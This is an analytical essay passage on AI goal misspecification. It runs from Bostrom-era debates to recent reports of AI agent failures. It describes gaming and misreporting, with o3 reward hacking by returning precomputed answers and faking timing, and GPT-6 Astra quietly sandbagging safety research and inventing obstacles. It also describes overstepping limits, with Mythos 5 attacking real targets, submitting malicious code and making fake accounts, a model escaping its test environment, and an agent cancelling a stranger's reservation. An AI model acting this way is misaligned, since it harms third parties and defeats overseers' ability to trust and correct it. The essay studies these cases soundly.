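Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence might know nobody wanted electrodes, as many people object when they hear these examples: "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. It would care what they meant only when that helped it achieve its goal, for example by letting it appear obedient until nobody could stop it. Unlike the magic Wiener described, which carries out requests literally, Bostrom's AI can understand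 the purpose of a request perfectly and still not be motivated by it.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post about this chapter, proposed a wish he thought no machine could pervert. It asks the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing else, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. He argued that if an AI cannot interpret that last condition, there is no reason to think it can interpret "make 10 paperclips" either. This is a good objection to stories in which a machine understands the request but not the safety clause. It works less well where programmers have to define both in code, since a paperclip is much easier to define than a disturbance.

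Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, called such machines incoherent. He argued that an AI clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its concepts are vague, its knowledge incomplete and its reasoning open to error. Yet the AI in the doomsday stories concludes that happiness means a dopamine drip, and no one's protests make it reconsider. Loosemore called this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and traced it to an imagined design in which logical statements encode the goals. He preferred a design in which behaviour emerges from a very large number of weak constraints, so that no single badly worded goal can control it. He counted the roughly seven billion humans as working examples of this design, and said the logical design had none.

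He also proposed safeguard code that makes the AI check with its programmers whenever its plans might not match their intentions. Yudkowsky had objected that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why it would do so before checking whether they minded. He has a point, because an AI scored on approval gains by manufacturing it, whereas a rule against acting without permission forbids the rewiring itself. The rule still has to cover subtler ways of getting permission, such as describing the plan misleadingly.

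His charge of incoherence is weaker. An AI can doubt whether a plan will produce happiness, and revise it, without doubting that it should produce happiness. It can learn from human protests that people dislike the plan, but that gives it no reason to stop unless its goal gives weight to what people like.

Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) questioned whether goals and beliefs separate neatly. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a simulated world. If a paperclip must have some chance of holding paper, an AI that destroys all the paper and everyone who uses it fails at its own goal. Programmers could not answer all such questions in advance, so the AI would have to work out what its goal is.

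This leads to a puzzle that Petersen named after David Hume. Learning requires a standard of correctness, and any standard for correcting a final goal seems to be the real final goal. Petersen proposed coherence as the standard. People fill in vague aims by finding a version that fits their other aims and what they know of the world, which is roughly how Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money. An AI that did the same would reason about its ends as well as its means, and Petersen thought ethics could begin to enter through that reasoning.

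Petersen's argument from coherence to ethics began with how an agent treats its own future. A woman who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays books cheap, painful surgery for a Tuesday, knowing that she will try to cancel when the day comes. She has to plot against her later self, so she hardly looks like one rational agent pursuing one goal. Petersen inferred that a coherent agent has to treat its future selves as partners. This doesn't establish that it would care about other people, and he acknowledged the objection that a coherent Caligula could seek to maximize suffering. His argument also covers only goals too complex to write down, whereas Bostrom's reward signal needs hardly any interpretation.

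### When the goal goes in

Rob Bensinger had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in 2013. He wrote that a superintelligent machine can work out what people value but will not necessarily adopt those values. Telling it to do what people mean is difficult because programmers have to put that instruction into the "seed", the first, simple version of the AI, which does not yet understand it. They have to do this without a superintelligence to help them. By the time the system has improved itself enough to understand the instruction, it is already acting on whatever they managed to write.

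Bensinger's reply assumes that programmers install a goal before the system understands human concepts, and that the system keeps this goal as it improves. Bostrom made a similar assumption when he observed that programming languages have no built-in term for "happiness", so a definition must eventually be written in terms of mathematical operators and the contents of memory. If a machine understood human concepts well while its goals could still be changed, people might use those concepts to specify what they wanted.

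Large language models learn in roughly that order. Developers first train them to predict human writing, which gives them a working grasp of words like "happiness" and "safely", and then train them to follow instructions.

In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that this should make people more optimistic. Others objected that he had missed the distinction between understanding human values and caring about them. He replied that he understood the distinction, and that his claim was about what the models do. They carry out instructions as people intend them and, by default, let people shut them down. He considered this evidence that the problem was easier than many had feared, but did not say that it settled the matter for much more capable systems.

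One opponent answered that Bostrom had predicted good behaviour from weak systems, and that the models of 2023 could hardly pursue long-term goals. Barnett said this rebuttal would be valid only if the models were pretending, which he doubted. His opponent then pointed to the sponsor's AI, which behaves well at first without pretending. Barnett accepted that models might stop being safe as they became more intelligent, but still thought the evidence should shift people's views. He seems right. The sponsor story explains how good behaviour might end, but if good behaviour from increasingly general systems never counted as evidence, neither side could learn from it. The two agreed it was probably good news that AI systems had gained general knowledge before the ability to pursue long-term goals.

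Yudkowsky thought critics had misread his post. In May 2024 he added a note at the top saying that the post was never about what a superintelligence could not predict or understand, which was why its example was a mindless pump and not an AI. In a longer reply, he said the post was about how much information has to get into a system's preferences, and he gave 13,333 bits, or that many yes-or-no answers, purely as an example. The post did not claim that getting this information in would be hard. Predicting what people would say about the burning building takes only knowledge, which he had always expected a superintelligence to have.

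The original post supports him, since the pump has no beliefs. But one critic replied that models now understand human values before they are dangerous, so training can aim at that understanding. The owner would have to supply all 13,333 bits to a device that knows nothing about people, while a system that has already learned what people mean by a safe rescue might need only a short pointer to that concept. The remaining difficulty is making sure the pointer picks out the right concept. Another critic asked Yudkowsky how capable an AI would have to be before the problem appeared, and proposed a test case: a model that can pursue goals over several months, carries out instructions as intended and still lets people switch it off.

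*Varieties of Doom*, a November 2025 essay by a writer known as jdp, revived the argument about Bostrom. jdp quoted the passage that begins "The AI may indeed understand" and argued that, contrary to Bostrom, AIs will probably understand the goals people give them *before* they are superintelligent. A critic objected that the passage says the AI does understand. jdp replied that the disagreement was about timing. Programmers would use a good concept of happiness if they had access to one when they set the goal, jdp reasoned, so Bostrom must have expected no such concept to be available until the AI was too powerful to correct. Another commenter answered that a concept can exist inside a machine without anyone being able to use it to specify a goal.

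The critic was right about the quotation, and jdp offered a clearer wording. The point about timing is also fair, given what Bostrom wrote about programming languages, but it weakens the electrode example less than it first seems to. In that example, Bostrom explicitly supposes that the programmers have somehow solved the problem of defining happiness. The AI still chooses the endless minute of ecstasy because happiness is not all that people want, so a better concept of happiness would not have helped. The programmers needed the AI to act on what they meant, not on something close to it, such as whatever earns a high score. Language models may make that possible, but jdp did not expect it to happen by default, and wrote that naively training a system against another model's judgements would definitely give bad results.

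## How AI agents' failures compare with the stories

In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan compared AI agents, products that people were already using, to genies. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. In their definition, a genie grants "a wish exactly as worded, to the regret of the wisher".

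### The Genie coefficient

*Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, proposes a way to measure how genie-like an agent is. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which measures how far incomes are from perfect equality. The Genie coefficient would measure how far an agent's conduct is from what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean.

Schneier and Raghavan describe two kinds of failure by AI agents, apart from plain mistakes such as fetching the wrong quarter's sales figures. In a Dionysus failure, named after the Greek god who granted Midas's wish, the agent misreads the request. For example, someone asks for help with spam calls, and the agent changes his phone number. They quote an old joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which a person asks whether there is water in the refrigerator and is told yes,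 in the cells of the eggplant. In a golem failure, named after the clay guardian of Jewish legend, the agent understands the request but disregards everything else to fulfil it. For example, an agent asked to buy a concert ticket poses as millions of buyers and crowds out everyone else. A single task can involve both failures.

Each task in the test would contain a trap, such as a shortcut that satisfies the words of the request but that a reasonable person would reject. The agent would work in an isolated copy of a real system, with real tools it could misuse, and some tasks would be impossible to complete honestly. People would then have to judge what the agent did.

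Testers would score Dionysus and golem failures both separately and jointly, based on the agent's worst behaviour, and would weight each failure by its harm. This weighting can change which agent looks safer. Suppose one agent misreads ten requests in a hundred, causing 1 unit of harm each time, and another misbehaves once, causing 50. The second has fewer failures but does five times as much harm. Testers would also run the same model in different harnesses, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and limits its freedom, to find out which limits prevent failures. They would also have to check that the agent completes tasks, because one that refused every request would otherwise score perfectly.

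This is still a proposal. The essay gives no formula or results, and Schneier and Raghavan expect the first versions to be crude. Relying on human judges is sensible, but two panels could easily disagree about what a reasonable person would have meant.

### The gym booking

One of their examples is an agent that they say got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The story comes from an ABC News report of 10 August 2026, and the original events were less dramatic than their version.

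According to Information Age, which retold the ABC report, an Australian using the name Andrew asked OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a person's behalf, to book his morning workouts. It got around the gym's restrictions and booked classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waitlist. The agent replied that it had tested this by removing the person in first place and that "it actually went through", which moved Andrew from fourth to third. He asked it to put the person back, but it could not.

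So the agent removed one person from a waiting list, and Andrew was still third in line. The next day's notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber-security agency, also mentions only one customer. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the request as starting with a sold-out class. Retelling has made the story neater, as happened with the Midas story when later versions gave him a daughter.

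The evidence is also thin. It comes from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted him for that reason. He was reportedly using an unspecified Claude model from Anthropic. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said the latest models from the leading companies would usually refuse to do such a thing.

The agent's handling of the waitlist was a golem failure, because it left out the stranger, an omitted variable like the ones in the Midas section. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology, told Information Age that the agent had "interpreted the goal literally", but that is hard to accept in this case. The agent moved Andrew up, as he wanted, although he had asked only *whether* it could. An assistant that took him literally would have answered the question. Moving up a queue does, however, require someone else to leave it or drop back.

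### Would clearer wording help?

Schneier and Raghavan write that AI cannot yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. If that were the only problem, stating the context should fix it. One reader of their essay suggested doing this by telling the agent not to do things no reasonable person would want.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes systems that get a high score from a test or training signal without doing the intended task. In one case, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead of calculating, the program found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already worked out, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to finish almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered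 "no" every time.

On another task, METR tried four additions to the instructions and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the problem the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt described the work as helping scientists whose research had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

METR contrasts this with an earlier case, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. That program did not know what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to play, so it could not have known that it was exploiting the scoring. "Literal-minded" describes that program fairly well, but not o3, which could say what the user wanted and still did something else.

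How often AI agents reward hack depends heavily on the task. METR caught o3 doing it in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another, where the model could read the entire scoring function. People who attempted the same tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated similarly.

o3's confession calls for caution. On some tasks, it reliably answered that its shortcuts were what the user wanted. A "no" given afterwards also doesn't prove that the user's intention played any part when o3 chose its plan. METR also raises the possibility that models treat its tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

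That last excuse is weaker when the conduct affects people outside the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says this caused no real-world harm.

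Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Researchers replayed the scenario in simulated copies for UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), studied how the model reasoned and acted, and asked it about the scope of the exercise. In the technical report on these experiments, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model again gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though Mythos 5 stood out.

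These replays were simulations, so a model that suspected as much was right, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence. That seems right, since Mythos 5 had used the same reasoning in July, when the maintainer was real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were simulated. In the September paper, it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

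To get better evidence, Anthropic's researchers restarted models partway through the incidents and edited what the models could see. The results differed between models. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise included it because it shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository in an incident before AISI's. Stronger hints that its surroundings were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous.

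Mythos 5 was capable of reading the hints correctly. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, without the task's history, these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had shown "biased reasoning", by interpreting the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and "recklessness", by continuing to try to solve its task even when this could lead to harm.

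Of these incidents, Opus 4.7's confusion over the company's name is the closest to a misread wish, and better information largely fixed it. Better information helped much less with Mythos 5 and o3. Bostrom's reply that a genie may know what people meant and not care fits those two better, but not exactly, because Mythos 5 did stop when the evidence left no room for doubt. An internal research model also broke off its attack once it realised that its target was real, though in most reruns it carried on. This behaviour is less like a genie's than like that of a person who would rather not find out whose property they are damaging.

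In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models always said first, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure implies for real systems.

### Whose wish?

Anthropic found no evidence in its four incidents that the models had goals beyond the task they were given. In the old tales, the genie or broom obeys one person, so that finding would settle whose wish it was granting. It doesn't settle whose wishes a language model was following, because the model has a user who types the request and a developer who wants it to behave in certain ways. During training, it also had a grader, the program, model or person that scored its work.

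Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that the grader scores highly, including cheating that the developer never intended to reward. METR's tests gave o3 no reward for its scores, so METR regards the cheating it saw there as behaviour that o3 had learned in training.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue, as Soares did in his 2017 talk, that a trained system may pursue something that nobody stated, even in the scoring rules. Instead of the talk's example of birth control, the book uses sucralose, which satisfies an evolved taste for energy-rich food while supplying almost no energy. If they are right, even a perfectly worded objective would not be enough, because the words only decide which behaviour gets rewarded.

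In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for one unstated goal, pleasing the grader. A grader and a user usually both want a correct answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model is trying to please. The researchers therefore took versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

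Comparing stages of one run is a good design because the versions differ mainly in how much training they have had. But it is only one run, and the versions lacked safety training, so the result doesn't show how strongly a released model would favour its grader. Reinforcement learning also doesn't strengthen every bad habit. Anthropic found some biased reasoning in its own training runs, but the rate did not rise as training went on, and more alignment training reduced it.

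Unlike the genies in the tales, these systems are scored, and another incident from July 2026 suggests that this affects how they behave. Schneier and Raghavan write that an unreleased OpenAI model left its isolated test environment and broke into another company to steal the answers. METR investigated the break-in, at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them, rather than stealing the answers.

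### Work that quietly gets worse

The magic in the stories does what was asked. The broom fetches water, although nobody can stop it, and Mr White gets his £200. By contrast, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a model that sometimes did not do its assigned work and did not disclose this. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they gave it certain kinds of safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research, and about 16% when it was framed as research on making models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

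The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these would arguably have been right. Instead, the researchers got poor work that looked like an honest attempt, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

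GPT-6 Astra's results depended on the stated purpose of the work. A system that followed instructions literally would have ignored that purpose and done equally well on both versions. Wording therefore mattered here for the opposite reason to the one in the tales.

Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, gives guidance on both problems. It asks Claude to interpret what people want "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. If Claude can't find a proper way to make a user's code pass its tests, it should say so rather than rig the code to pass. If it declines part of a task, it should say that too, rather than hand over weaker work and pretend to have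 done its best. The constitution also tells Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, a conclusion Mythos 5 kept reaching in July.
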